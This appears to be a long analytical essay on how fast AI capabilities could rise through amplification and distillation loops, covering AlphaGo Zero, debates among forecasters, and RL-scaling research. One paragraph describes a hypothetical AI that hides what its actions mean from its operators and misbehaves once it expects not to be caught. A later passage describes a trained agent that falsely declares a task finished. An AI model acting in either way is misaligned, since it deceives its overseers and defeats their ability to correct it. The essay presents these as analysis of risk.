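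Observers get this notice even if progress is fast. By Forethought's rule of thumb, using ten times the inference compute is equivalent to using about five times the pre-training compute, so a hundredfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to about a 25-fold increase in pre-training compute. Labs raised pre-training compute about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, so the same gain would have taken two years at that rate. A lab that distils this gain in one year is progressing twice as fast as it would have by scaling up pre-training alone, and observers still get a year's notice. The rule is rough, and the essay warns against relying on it too much.

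The notice can also be much longer than one round of training, because the amplified system can show a skill many rounds before the distilled one has it. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in 40 days, which works out at 1,960 rounds of about half an hour each. With search, the amplified system took less than 36 hours to surpass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Without search, the distilled network still hadn't reached that level after 40 days.

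But the public, unlike DeepMind, couldn't watch this happen. Outsiders get no preview if a lab keeps its amplified systems internal. If each round takes four months and the lab releases only every third model, the public sees a year's progress at once. Forethought noted in early 2025 that the EU's AI Act would count the compute involved but require oversight only once the company deployed the model. Forethought expected such secrecy to lead to less regulation and a more abrupt shock, and recommended that labs disclose their current capabilities and immediate plans.

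Short rounds also leave less time to respond. A week's notice may be enough for a lab's safety team to stop a training run, but no legislature can respond in a week. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the length of each round a neglected parameter. Growth can approach infinity by a finite date only if rounds shorten rapidly towards zero length. If rounds always take months, this can't happen, although growth could still be faster than exponential.

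The preview also fails if a skill appears only after training. Once extra inference compute stops helping, further progress takes substantial research. An observer who spends 100 or even 100,000 times as much on inference may see no sign of a skill that the model gains in its next training run. A model trained on checked successes can also end up better than the amplified system that produced them.

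On long tasks, it is easy to miss the amplified system's preview of what the next model will be able to do. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes about 1% of 20-step tasks, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 82%. If nobody pays to run the amplified system on the whole task, the improvement from one model to the next looks like a jump.

Even a perfect preview of a model's abilities would not show how it will behave. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect to get caught. A slightly more capable AI that could hide everything would misbehave. In this example, a smooth rise in ability leads to a sudden change in behaviour, so a lab that waits for a small misdeed as a warning may never get one.

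### If the first human-level systems are expensive

Toby Ord, in an essay for Forethought, gives another reason to expect a gentler start if labs put the extra inference compute into customers' answers instead of training. After a lab trains a model, it can use the same chips to run copies of it, millions of them by the estimate of Anthropic's Dario Amodei. If each answer takes 100 times the compute, the chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, so two million copies would be reduced to the equivalent of 20,000. The lab could instead run every copy at a hundredth of the speed. Amodei put the usual speed at 10 to 100 times a person's, so the slower copies would work at a tenth of human speed to full human speed.

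The price also rises. An hour of human-level work that would have cost $2 could now cost up to $200, which is more than most people earn in an hour. A company couldn't easily profit by replacing its staff and then use the money to rent chips for more copies of the AI. For a while, safety researchers could study human-level AI, and world leaders could see it demonstrated, before it transformed society.

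This argument is weakened by the fact that distillation exists to remove the extra cost. In the audit example, the expensive period lasts a year. A lab can also use its 20,000 copies for AI research instead of selling them, and even $200 an hour might be a bargain there if they are as good as its best people. High prices would therefore delay the effects on the wider economy more than they would delay the research loop.

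### Lambert on friction

Sceptics in 2026 focused their arguments on the research loop. In March, Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that models are improving themselves, but that this won't cause a fast takeoff. A runaway process would need a closed loop, in which each improvement leads to a bigger one and nothing is lost. Lambert expects plenty of loss, and thinks progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

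One reason is that agents are best at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a set of texts, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the challenge in post-training is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other things. During his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, people were very excited about AutoML, which searched automatically for better network designs and settings, but it never changed his job.

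Another reason is that extra agents help less and less. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents and perhaps something from 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to come up with the same ideas. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share p of the work can be split among n workers and the rest can't, then

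speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

| Agents | Speed-up if they can split 90% of the work | Speed-up if they can split 99% |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| **100** | 9.2 | 50 |
| **10,000** | 10 | 99 |

With 90%, the last 9,900 agents add almost nothing. The remaining constraints are the judgement of a few top researchers and the time experiments take. Lambert adds that people will still decide who gets the compute. Leaders may let agents run small optimisations that cost less than $1 million a day, but are unlikely to hand over billions of dollars' worth of compute for whole projects.

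Lambert thought it would be nearly impossible to direct 10,000 agents at one problem, but later that year OpenAI did so to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematics may be unusually suitable for this, though, because proving a theorem doesn't require month-long experiments.

Patel (2026) gave the best general answer in November, arguing in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI research resembles the mathematics that models had just become so good at. He thinks AIs as good as the best human researchers are at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. The judgement of a few people would then no longer be the limit. In the table, moving from the 90% column to the 99% column raises the highest possible speed-up from 10 to 100. So the disagreement is mostly about how much of the work people will still have to do, which Amdahl's law doesn't determine.

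Readers objected that somebody has to define progress before an AI can pursue it, and that defining it is most of the work. Patel replied that some measures already exist, such as a model's error in predicting text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also thinks that real advances carry over to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also works for images and much else. They first debugged reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs.

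Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared public collections of training text and network designs from 2019 to 2026, using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They found that data explained more of the progress in pre-training than design did. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and better ways to generate text. This is work for machine-learning researchers rather than experts in other fields, so an AI that can do machine-learning research could presumably do it too. The argument is good for pre-training but weaker for post-training, since labs still pay accountants, programmers and other specialists to write tasks.

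If Patel is right, AI will make as much progress in one year as it made in the about six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. That progress could still be smooth, with every intermediate model appearing in order, but it would be very different from Lambert's straight line.

### Naam's case against an explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimated that the research loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects AI to progress incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology.

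Suppose each advance helps to produce a further advance r times as large. The process sustains itself only if r reaches 1. Below that, the total is 1 + r + r² + …, or 1/(1 − r). A loop five to ten times too weak to sustain itself has an r between 0.1 and 0.2, so feedback adds a useful 11% to 25% to the progress that would have happened anyway, but doesn't cause an explosion.

*Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's reasons. OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short chunks of research. Each gain in ability should speed up research less than the one before, and continued acceleration would take exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

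That last point was out of date in less than six weeks. In November the evaluation organisation METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In the simple calculation, the rate has risen from 1 to 2 and AI would account for 0.8 of the new rate of 2, which makes r about 0.4, well above Naam's range but still below 1. Smith cautions that the METR finding relies on private data and Anthropic's own measure of ability, and invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, adds that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had an interest in showing acceleration.

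The point about short chunks is true but a poor guide to the future. Patel observes that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and solved a Millennium Prize problem three years later. Naam's argument from rising costs has held up better. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last.

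Naam said that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the field needs better data. Other doubters also think an intelligence explosion is possible. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel reports the odds from a conversation between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts that chance above 50%.

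## The case that the loop can give a rapid rise

Naam and Lambert doubt that AI can speed up AI research enough to cause an explosion, but a training loop can produce very fast progress without the AI doing any research. AlphaGo Zero is the clearest example. In 2017 it started with random moves and within three days was far stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 international titles. People who expect a fast takeoff cite this result, which those who expect gradual progress have had to explain.

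### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero's network outputs a probability P(a) for each move a and an estimate v of who will win, from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Earlier versions of AlphaGo first trained on thousands of human games (DeepMind, 2017). AlphaGo Zero's network started with random parameters, so its first outputs were useless.

Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. In each one it follows a line of play until it reaches a position it hasn't examined yet. It gets the network's value for that position and uses it to update the average value of every move along the line. At each point, it follows the move with the largest

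Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and N is the total for all moves. The constant c sets how much the program explores. Early on, the second term favours moves to which the network gives a high probability. That term shrinks as simulations accumulate, and the search concentrates on the moves with high average values.

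Suppose the network gives move A 70% and move B 30%, but the search keeps rating the positions after B higher. Perhaps 400 of the 1,600 simulations go through A and 1,200 through B. The program then plays A 25% of the time and B 75%. Moves chosen using these search probabilities, π, are usually much stronger than moves chosen using the network's own probabilities.

When the game ends, the rules determine the result, z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce

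(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log P(a) + λ‖θ‖²

If the network's value was 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is 0.64. The second term compares the network's move probabilities with those from the search. It is about 0.99 in the example, and would fall to its minimum of about 0.56 if the network learned to give the moves 25% and 75%. The last term discourages large parameters. The updated network then guides the search in the next games.

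The first term lets game results correct the network's mistakes, which the search could otherwise reinforce because it relies on the network's values. If the network wrongly values a position as winning, the program will keep losing from there, and training on those results will lower the value. Christiano's scheme has no equivalent of z to provide this correction.

### From random play to a plateau

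*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), a walk-through of DeepMind's paper of the same name, gives examples of how the program played at different stages.

| Training time | AlphaGo Zero's play |
|---|---|
| **3 hours** | Captured stones greedily, like a human beginner |
| **19 hours** | Showed the basics of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive |
| **36 hours** | Surpassed AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months |
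| **72 hours** | Beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 |
| **40 days** | Beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier program, by 89 games to 11 |

The last row comes from a separate 40-day run with a larger network. That run took 29 million games, which at 25,000 games a round makes 1,160 rounds of about 50 minutes each. Ord's essay wrongly gives it 4.9 million games and 1,960 rounds. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college, give 4.9 million games for the three-day run, which makes 196 rounds, or one every 22 minutes.

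AlphaGo Zero used four of Google's specialised chips in its match against AlphaGo Lee, which used 48. Training took much more hardware. At 0.4 seconds a move, a 200-move game lasts 80 seconds, so DeepMind must have run about 1,500 games at once to finish 4.9 million in three days.

An Elo gap of d points implies odds of 10^(d/400) to 1, so a player 200 points ahead wins about three games in four. AlphaGo Zero's final rating of 5,185 was 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee's, which implies odds of about 4,000 to 1. Search accounted for 2,130 of AlphaGo Zero's points. But ratings from self-play tend to overstate gaps at the top, so the exact odds are unreliable.

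The curve flattened when the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the search, though there may still have been better moves to find. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) describes Facebook researchers' open reimplementation of DeepMind's method. Doubling the search for the final model still raised its rating by about 200 points. Amplification was still working, so the limit was probably in distillation.

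### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took the result as evidence for his side of an old argument with the economist Robin Hanson. "Foom" is their word for one AI system rapidly becoming more capable than the rest of the world. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected AI to need a large stock of specialised knowledge and components, which many companies would build up over time. AlphaGo Zero used none of the tactics that Go players had developed over centuries, yet it played better than the version that learned from human players. It was also simpler, with one network instead of two.

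The speed of progress in Go surprised even Yudkowsky, who wrote that he would have lost money betting against it. In about two years, Go programs went from nowhere near beating a professional to so far above human level that further improvement hardly seemed worthwhile. He had expected such a rapid rise from an AI that redesigns itself. AlphaGo Zero did not redesign itself, which suggested to him that a better design could be enough to produce one.

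Hanson replied that simple tools had long given superhuman results on particular tasks. Computers sort lists far better than people, and linear regression makes better predictions. But most software solves problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and programmers spend much of their effort managing the complexity. A foom would require one team to find the last tool that general intelligence needs. Hanson saw AlphaGo Zero as one more tool and saw no sign that it was close to the last. He thought AI progress, averaged over everything people do, had been slow enough that human-level systems might take centuries.

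That estimate has held up badly. Language models with much the same basic design now write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions. Hanson's idea that AI would draw on many specialised suppliers has held up better, since labs buy training tasks from a whole industry of them. But labs use all those tasks to train one general model, which customers don't have to assemble from parts.

Yudkowsky also thought the result showed that a single lab can pull far ahead. He suggested that Google's chips, DeepMind's expertise or both kept others from building the same thing. Facebook published its own version in February 2019, so any such barrier didn't last long. But a lead of about a year could still matter enormously if the system did more than play Go.

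### How far ahead of the trend was it?

Christiano was first interested in AlphaGo Zero for its relevance to safety. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, he hoped researchers could test safety methods directly in a system like it. He discussed AlphaGo Zero's speed in a 2021 conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky.

Go programs had improved by about 200 Elo points a year for decades, and by 2012 the best were strong amateurs. Christiano calculated that on this trend, with allowance for the extra computation AlphaGo used, its victory over the best humans came only slightly early. AlphaGo Zero was more impressive because it went so far beyond them. It was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012:

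3,200 points ÷ 200 points a year = 16 years of progress, in 5 years

That put it 11 years ahead of schedule. Christiano first subtracted about two years for better hardware during play, and some more for inflated ratings, but settled on about ten years after rechecking the figures. By AI Impacts' measure, this is a ten-year jump, and Christiano himself argues that such jumps are rare.

Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had picked, in hindsight, a measure that made the trend look smooth. He thought going from strong amateur to top professional in four years was a huge leap on any scale. Christiano answered that the graph he was using dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

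Christiano's main explanation for AlphaGo's jump was that few people had been working on Go. Go programs had received little investment before DeepMind, and AlphaGo took more engineering than any earlier attempt. He expects big jumps mostly in neglected areas, because once a technology matters, many people work on it and progress becomes more predictable. Chess programs received much more attention, and Astral Codex Ten lists their gradual improvement among his preferred examples. By this reasoning, a frontier lab shouldn't be able to get ten years ahead, because its competitors also spend billions of dollars on the same problem.

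Yudkowsky had made a different point about AlphaGo in Yudkowsky and Christiano, which was that it broke the trend in Go even though very little of its technology was new. If a few new ideas can do that, gradual improvement in the ingredients gives little warning of what happens when a lab combines them. Heavy investment makes it more likely that somebody tries the combination early, but doesn't guarantee it.

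Christiano conceded that if AI improving AI worked like AlphaZero, DeepMind's later version of the program, it would happen extremely fast, but he doesn't expect it to work that way. He would rather plot how long an AI would need to improve itself dramatically without human help, and he guessed that this time might halve every year. At that rate, a system that needs two hours would arrive years after one that needs two years.

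### Smooth by the round, fast by the calendar

AlphaGo Zero improved fairly steadily during training. An engineer at DeepMind could have tested a new version every 22 minutes without seeing an enormous jump. Someone who watched Lee Sedol's match in March 2016 and next heard about Go when the AlphaGo Zero paper came out in October 2017 would have seen a gain of 1,446 Elo points. At the old rate of progress, a gain of that size would have taken about seven years.

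Progress that is smooth across training steps can be very steep in calendar time. AlphaGo Zero improved quickly and continuously during training, but it appears as a jump in the yearly record of Go programs.

How quickly the loop can raise capability depends on how long each round takes. At one round a day, 196 rounds would take six and a half months, and at one a month they would take more than 16 years. Language model developers have documented far fewer rounds. DeepSeek went through about two while building R1, and Xiaomi distilled its specialists twice. Each of those rounds was much bigger than one of AlphaGo Zero's, so the count alone doesn't show how much such a loop can improve a model.

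### What Go has that other work lacks

Go suits this kind of training unusually well because the rules determine who won, games require only computing time, and nothing outside the board affects the result.

| | Reliable checker | Cheap attempts | Closed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Go** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Mathematics** | Yes, once someone has stated the theorem formally | For short proofs | Yes |
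| **Programming** | Partly, since tests miss some errors | Usually | Partly, since programs depend on users and other software |
| **Open-ended work** | Rarely | Rarely | No |

Mathematics comes closest. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones, and no experiment is needed. It can't check whether the formal statement matches the question a mathematician had in mind, or whether the theorem is interesting, but it is equally reliable however many proofs it checks, and getting an invalid proof past it is very hard.

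AI progress in mathematics has been faster than gradualists expected. In late 2021, Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at 16% or more. Christiano's first estimate was under 4%, although he allowed for quick gains once labs put more money into a neglected area. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. A year later, school competitions were no longer much of a test, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

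These results support the idea that models improve fastest where somebody can check their answers. GPT-6's strength in mathematics and weakness at video editing fit this pattern. But finding the Navier–Stokes solution took 10,000 agents, so it resembles AlphaGo Zero playing with search. The solution doesn't show that a later model can find such proofs with little compute, or that OpenAI got its models this far by repeating amplification and distillation.

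Mathematics also lacks an opponent. In self-play, the system plays a copy of itself, so its opponent is always about equally strong, and every game provides something to learn from because one copy wins and the other loses. In mathematics, a person or program has to keep supplying problems of the right difficulty.

In programming, attempts usually take little compute, but the checker is weaker. A model that trains against the same kind of tests for hundreds of rounds has many chances to find gaps in them. A formal proof that a program meets its specification would be a much stronger check, but the specification can also leave out something important.

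For open-ended work, even the time each attempt takes can be a problem. If a task takes a day because the model has to wait for other people to reply, 4.9 million attempts would take about nine years, even with 1,500 running at once. A person who played ten games a day would need almost 8,000 years to play the 29 million games of AlphaGo Zero's longer run. Where practice is slow, a similar loop would have to learn from far fewer examples.

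Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed world. He pointed out that people also had all the information they needed to play it well, yet took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. Anyone who expects slow progress elsewhere has to assume that the world contains many facts that even a very fast thinker would find hard to learn, and that an AI can't quickly pick them up from people. He wanted those who rely on this assumption to write it down and watch for evidence against it.

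The assumption is reasonable for some facts, such as a drug's effects over five years, which take five years to observe. But people have already written down a great deal of what they know, and language models learn much of it in pre-training, whereas AlphaGo Zero had to start from nothing. A model that has learned most of medicine may need only a few well-chosen experiments.

Labs might also avoid the problem if training on convenient tasks improves models at inconvenient ones. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra proposes testing competing views of AI progress by looking at how well training on games, simulations and a lab's own internal work carries over to messier tasks, such as booking flights. If it carries over well, a loop that runs mostly on mathematics and code could raise ability almost everywhere. The contrast between GPT-6's mathematics and its video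 editing suggests that much of the skill gained in training has so far not carried over to other tasks.

### Ord's argument for explosive growth

Toby Ord describes two ways a lab could train on answers that took a model a lot of compute to produce. The lab could use them once, as high-quality text for pre-training the next model. He expects this mainly to revive progress from pre-training, which seemed to be running short of good text. Or the lab could repeat amplification and distillation many times, as DeepMind did, which he thinks could lead to explosive growth in capabilities.

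He gives two main reasons. First, a round of amplification and distillation may be much shorter than the gap between major pre-training runs. Second, a language model is general, so the loop might improve its reasoning about almost anything. Earlier self-improving systems either worked in one narrow domain, such as Go, or improved only some of the abilities they needed and were held back by the rest.

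By Ord's rule of thumb, a hundredfold increase in inference compute improves a model about as much as two years of growth in pre-training compute at the 2020–2024 rate. If each round uses a hundred times more inference compute to amplify the model, and distillation keeps the whole gain, one round a month would produce as much progress in a year as 24 years of scaling at that rate. If distillation kept only a tenth of each gain, the loop would still progress 2.4 times as fast as pre-training did in those years.

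The 24 years is an upper bound. Reaching it would require every new model to make good use of another hundredfold increase in computation, and its network to have room for everything it learned. A rough rule derived from today's models would also have to hold for much stronger ones. Even then, the gain would be the same each month, and progress would accelerate only if rounds became shorter or more productive.

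Ord calls AlphaGo Zero a proof of concept, because a small team at a leading lab used such a loop to go far beyond the previous state of the art. It is a proof of concept for loops with a perfect checker. Most work tasks lack one, so extending Ord's argument to them requires either a good substitute or a lot of transfer from tasks that have a perfect checker.

### When models judge subjective work

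In *AI 2027*, the substitute is the models' own judgement, which by early 2027 is good enough to train them on subjective tasks. This requires judging to be easier than doing, as it often is. Many people can recognise a clear explanation that they couldn't have written. The judge also has to improve with the model, or the model will stop improving once it meets the judge's standards.

The judge doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose 20% of a model's reports are good, and the judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. If each new model reproduces the mix of reports that the judge accepted, 69% of its reports will be good after one round and 95% after two.

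But suppose 5% of the original reports are bad in a way that the judge never detects. The share of good reports now rises to 74% after three rounds, and a team that stopped there would conclude that the method works. After that the share starts to fall, because the judge rejects a tenth of the good reports in every round and none of the undetected bad ones. After 14 rounds, the undetected bad reports outnumber the good ones.

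AlphaGo Zero could go through 196 rounds because the rules of Go have no blind spots of this kind. With subjective work, something outside the loop has to find the judge's blind spots and correct them before they spread. If people do this by reading reports, the loop can't run much faster than they can read.

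## Whether the gains shrink from round to round

Ord's upper bound, 24 years of progress in one, assumes that every round adds as much as the one before. Suppose instead that each round adds c times as much as the previous one. If the first round adds g points of ability, then round k, counting from zero, adds g × cᵏ, and the total after n rounds is

g + gc + gc² + … + gcⁿ⁻¹ = g(1 − cⁿ)/(1 − c)

Suppose the first round adds g points of ability and each later round adds c times as much as the one before. If c is below 1, the total gain approaches a ceiling of g/(1 − c). If c is exactly 1, ability rises by g every round, and if c is above 1, growth accelerates. With g = 10 and c = 0.7, the first four rounds add 10, 7, 4.9 and 3.4 points, and the ceiling is about 33.

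| c | After 1 round | After 3 | After 10 | After 20 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.7** | 10 | 21.9 | 32.4 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| **0.9** | 10 | 27.1 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 100 |
| **1** | 10 | 30 | 100 | 200 | None |
| **1.1** | 10 | 33.1 | 159 | 573 | None |

The first few rounds look smooth whether each round's gain is 0.9, 1 or 1.1 times the previous one. After three rounds, the three totals are only a few points apart, which could easily be less than the error in a benchmark. By round 20, the total for 1.1 is more than six times the total for 0.9. A lab that has run two or three rounds therefore knows very little about how large the total gain will become.

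In Xiaomi's language-model experiment with specialists, the gain from the second round of distillation was only about 5% of the gain from the first. This is weak evidence of a trend, because it is a single ratio and the second round had new specialists in just two of the three fields.

Progress can be fast even if ability has a ceiling. If the first round takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the rounds together take 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months. With c = 0.7, each round adds less ability than the last, but progress still accelerates all the way to the ceiling, because the rounds shorten faster than the gains shrink. Ability rises by 1.7 points a month in the first round, 2.3 in the second and 3.3 in the third.

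With c = 1, the same schedule would give unlimited ability within a year, which is impossible. Real rounds must have some minimum length. If the minimum is a week, the rounds stop getting shorter after the sixth, and growth from then on is steady but very fast.

### What more training buys

Ord himself has given a reason to expect shrinking gains. In *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, he estimates that using 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning helps about as much as using 100 times more for inference. The estimate starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times more compute for inference raised the model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is roughly half the first, so matching the first should take another 100-fold increase in reinforcement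 learning compute, or 10,000 times more in total.

At first, scaling up reinforcement learning was still worthwhile because it added little to the total compute used for training. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. Once the two use equal amounts, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times as large.

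Ord's rule implies a pattern that a fixed c can't describe. If every round uses the same amount of compute, and ability rises with the logarithm of the total, round 2 adds as much ability as rounds 3 and 4 together, or rounds 5 to 8 together. Ability has no ceiling, but each further gain of the same size takes twice as many rounds as the one before.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from longer answers, but finds the evidence for the 10,000 figure thin. OpenAI had removed the compute figures from its charts, and Ord had only a few points for estimating the slopes. Better algorithms can also make the slope steeper. In one comparison, at a much smaller scale than o1, a newer method's slope was more than twice that of GRPO.

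Epoch AI also points out that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. Distillation is one cause of the decline, along with better chips and more efficient software, though benchmark scores tend to overstate what distilled models can do.

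These figures measure how fast the price of existing abilities falls, whereas Ord was asking what it costs to reach new ones. The 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents used on the Navier–Stokes problem fit his prediction that further gains would come mostly from more reasoning. But Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute. So the point where one model stops improving with more inference compute doesn't limit its successors.

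Reinforcement learning has plateaus of its own. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits S-shaped curves to training results and finds that different methods level off at different heights. A simple curve of this shape is

score = 20 + 40 × C/(C + M)

where C is the compute used so far and M is the amount at the midpoint. The score is 24 at a tenth of M, 40 at M, 56 at ten times M and just under 60 at a hundred times M. The first two tenfold increases each add about 16 points and the third adds 3, so someone who measured only the first two would see no sign of a ceiling.

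Each ceiling is specific to a method and a starting model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that models with lower pre-training loss, which predict text better, reach higher scores after reinforcement learning. A lab can therefore start a new curve with a better pre-trained model, but it has to pay for the pre-training. It also can't safely assume that a curve from mathematics applies to office work, since *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no reinforcement learning scaling law holds for arbitrary environments.

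### Whether RLVR adds abilities

The training loop would have a ceiling if RLVR only made models more reliable at what they could already do. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a model solves each of ten problems on 10% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 10%, but its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises its success rate to 90% on six of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other four, pass@1 rises to 54% and pass@256 falls to 60%. A user who asks once gets a correct answer far more often, but the model has fewer problems to learn from in the next round, because RLVR needs at least an occasional success.

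In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues reported a pattern much like this. RLVR raised pass@1, but the original models often did as well or better when given many attempts. Newer work confirms the result for mathematics but finds exceptions elsewhere. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell. But the Qwen model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a task it had rarely solved before.

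They also compared the Qwen model's approaches to 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that hadn't appeared in any of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming question, the original model always compared every pair of positions, while the trained model usually used a faster binary search.

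Sixteen attempts are too few to show that an approach is new, since one that the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 in 44% of cases. Cheng and colleagues themselves explain the results by the reweighting of existing approaches. But reweighting can still give a model what is, for practical purposes, a new ability. A model that finds the right approach once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of finding it in 1,024, and if training makes the approach ten times as common, the chance rises to 64%.

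A little outside help can make a large difference. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of training on each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At the start of each round, the model attempted every training problem 256 times. The researchers picked ten problems it could barely solve and ten slightly too hard for it, and gave it a teacher's worked solutions to study. They then trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning on problems suited to its current level.

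Plain RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while this method raised it by 9.8. Models trained with this method solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the original models had never solved in 256 attempts. They left 350 problems unsolved in total, so they must have failed on 38 that the original models had solved.

The 2025 result therefore still describes plain RLVR on mathematics fairly well, at least for small models, but it doesn't hold for all reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues got past the limit by using a few dozen solutions from a teacher, which a fully self-contained loop wouldn't have.

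### What a teacher with the solution adds

On-policy self-distillation seems to get around this, since a model given the solution can teach itself token by token. Several experiments in 2026 tested how much the solution contributes.

*Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* describes a test in which the researchers gave the teacher a worked solution to a different problem and told it that the example was neither a solution nor a hint. The table gives the students' average accuracy on AIME 2024. For the last two rows, the researchers tested only the smaller model in this set-up.

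| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| **No training** | 23.2% | 28.5% |
| **The right solution** | 30.8% | 45.0% |
| **A solution to a different problem** | 31.5% | 55.8% |
| **Only the right final answer** | 18.7% | |
| **Nothing** | 1.2% | |

The unrelated solution did at least as well as the right one, giving the highest average accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark. Some extra context was necessary, but physics examples worked much worse than mathematics ones. The students were probably learning how a model behaves when given a good worked example, besides anything they learned about the problem itself.

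Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, measured the solution's contribution more directly. They wrote six kinds of reference for each of 5,319 problems, from the bare answer to a full record of the reasoning, and also trained students whose teacher saw no reference. With Qwen3-1.7B, training without a reference added 1.8 points on problems like those in training. Showing the teacher a polished solution raised the gain to 3.1 points, but the extra 1.3 points were no longer statistically significant once they corrected for testing six kinds of reference.

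This is compatible with the 1.2% in the table because the teachers were different. Zhang and colleagues let the teacher use its thinking mode while the student answered directly, so the teacher had an advantage even without a reference. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, both answered directly. A teacher with the same parameters, prompt and mode as its student initially makes exactly the same predictions, so the student can't learn anything useful from it.

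A teacher whose only advantage is thinking longer can help a student only until the student has absorbed that advantage. More training can also hurt. On a second model, SmolLM3-3B, using the full reasoning scored two points higher than using no reference after 50 training steps, but by step 100 every version was worse than the untrained model. When the students wrote long reasoning during training instead of short direct answers, the gains turned into losses for both models.

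For agents that take many steps, the solution can do harm. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that self-distillation could leave an agent worse than before training. In one case, the teacher, whose instructions named the right data source, solved the task in two steps. The trained student copied the confident two-step style but did not have the instructions. It looked in the wrong place, declared the task finished before computing anything, and submitted a variable it had never given a value.

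They got better results by showing the student the instructions while it practised, then using ordinary reinforcement learning on those attempts. Across three models and two sets of agent tasks, average scores were 7% to 58% higher than with plain GRPO. A separate model, which could see a reference solution, wrote the instructions. As in the experiment by Cai and colleagues, outside help enabled the student to succeed, and reinforcement learning then taught it to do so reliably.

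### When the checker is slightly wrong

Most of these experiments used tasks with known answers or good tests. When the checks are less reliable, the measured gains can keep growing while the real gains shrink.

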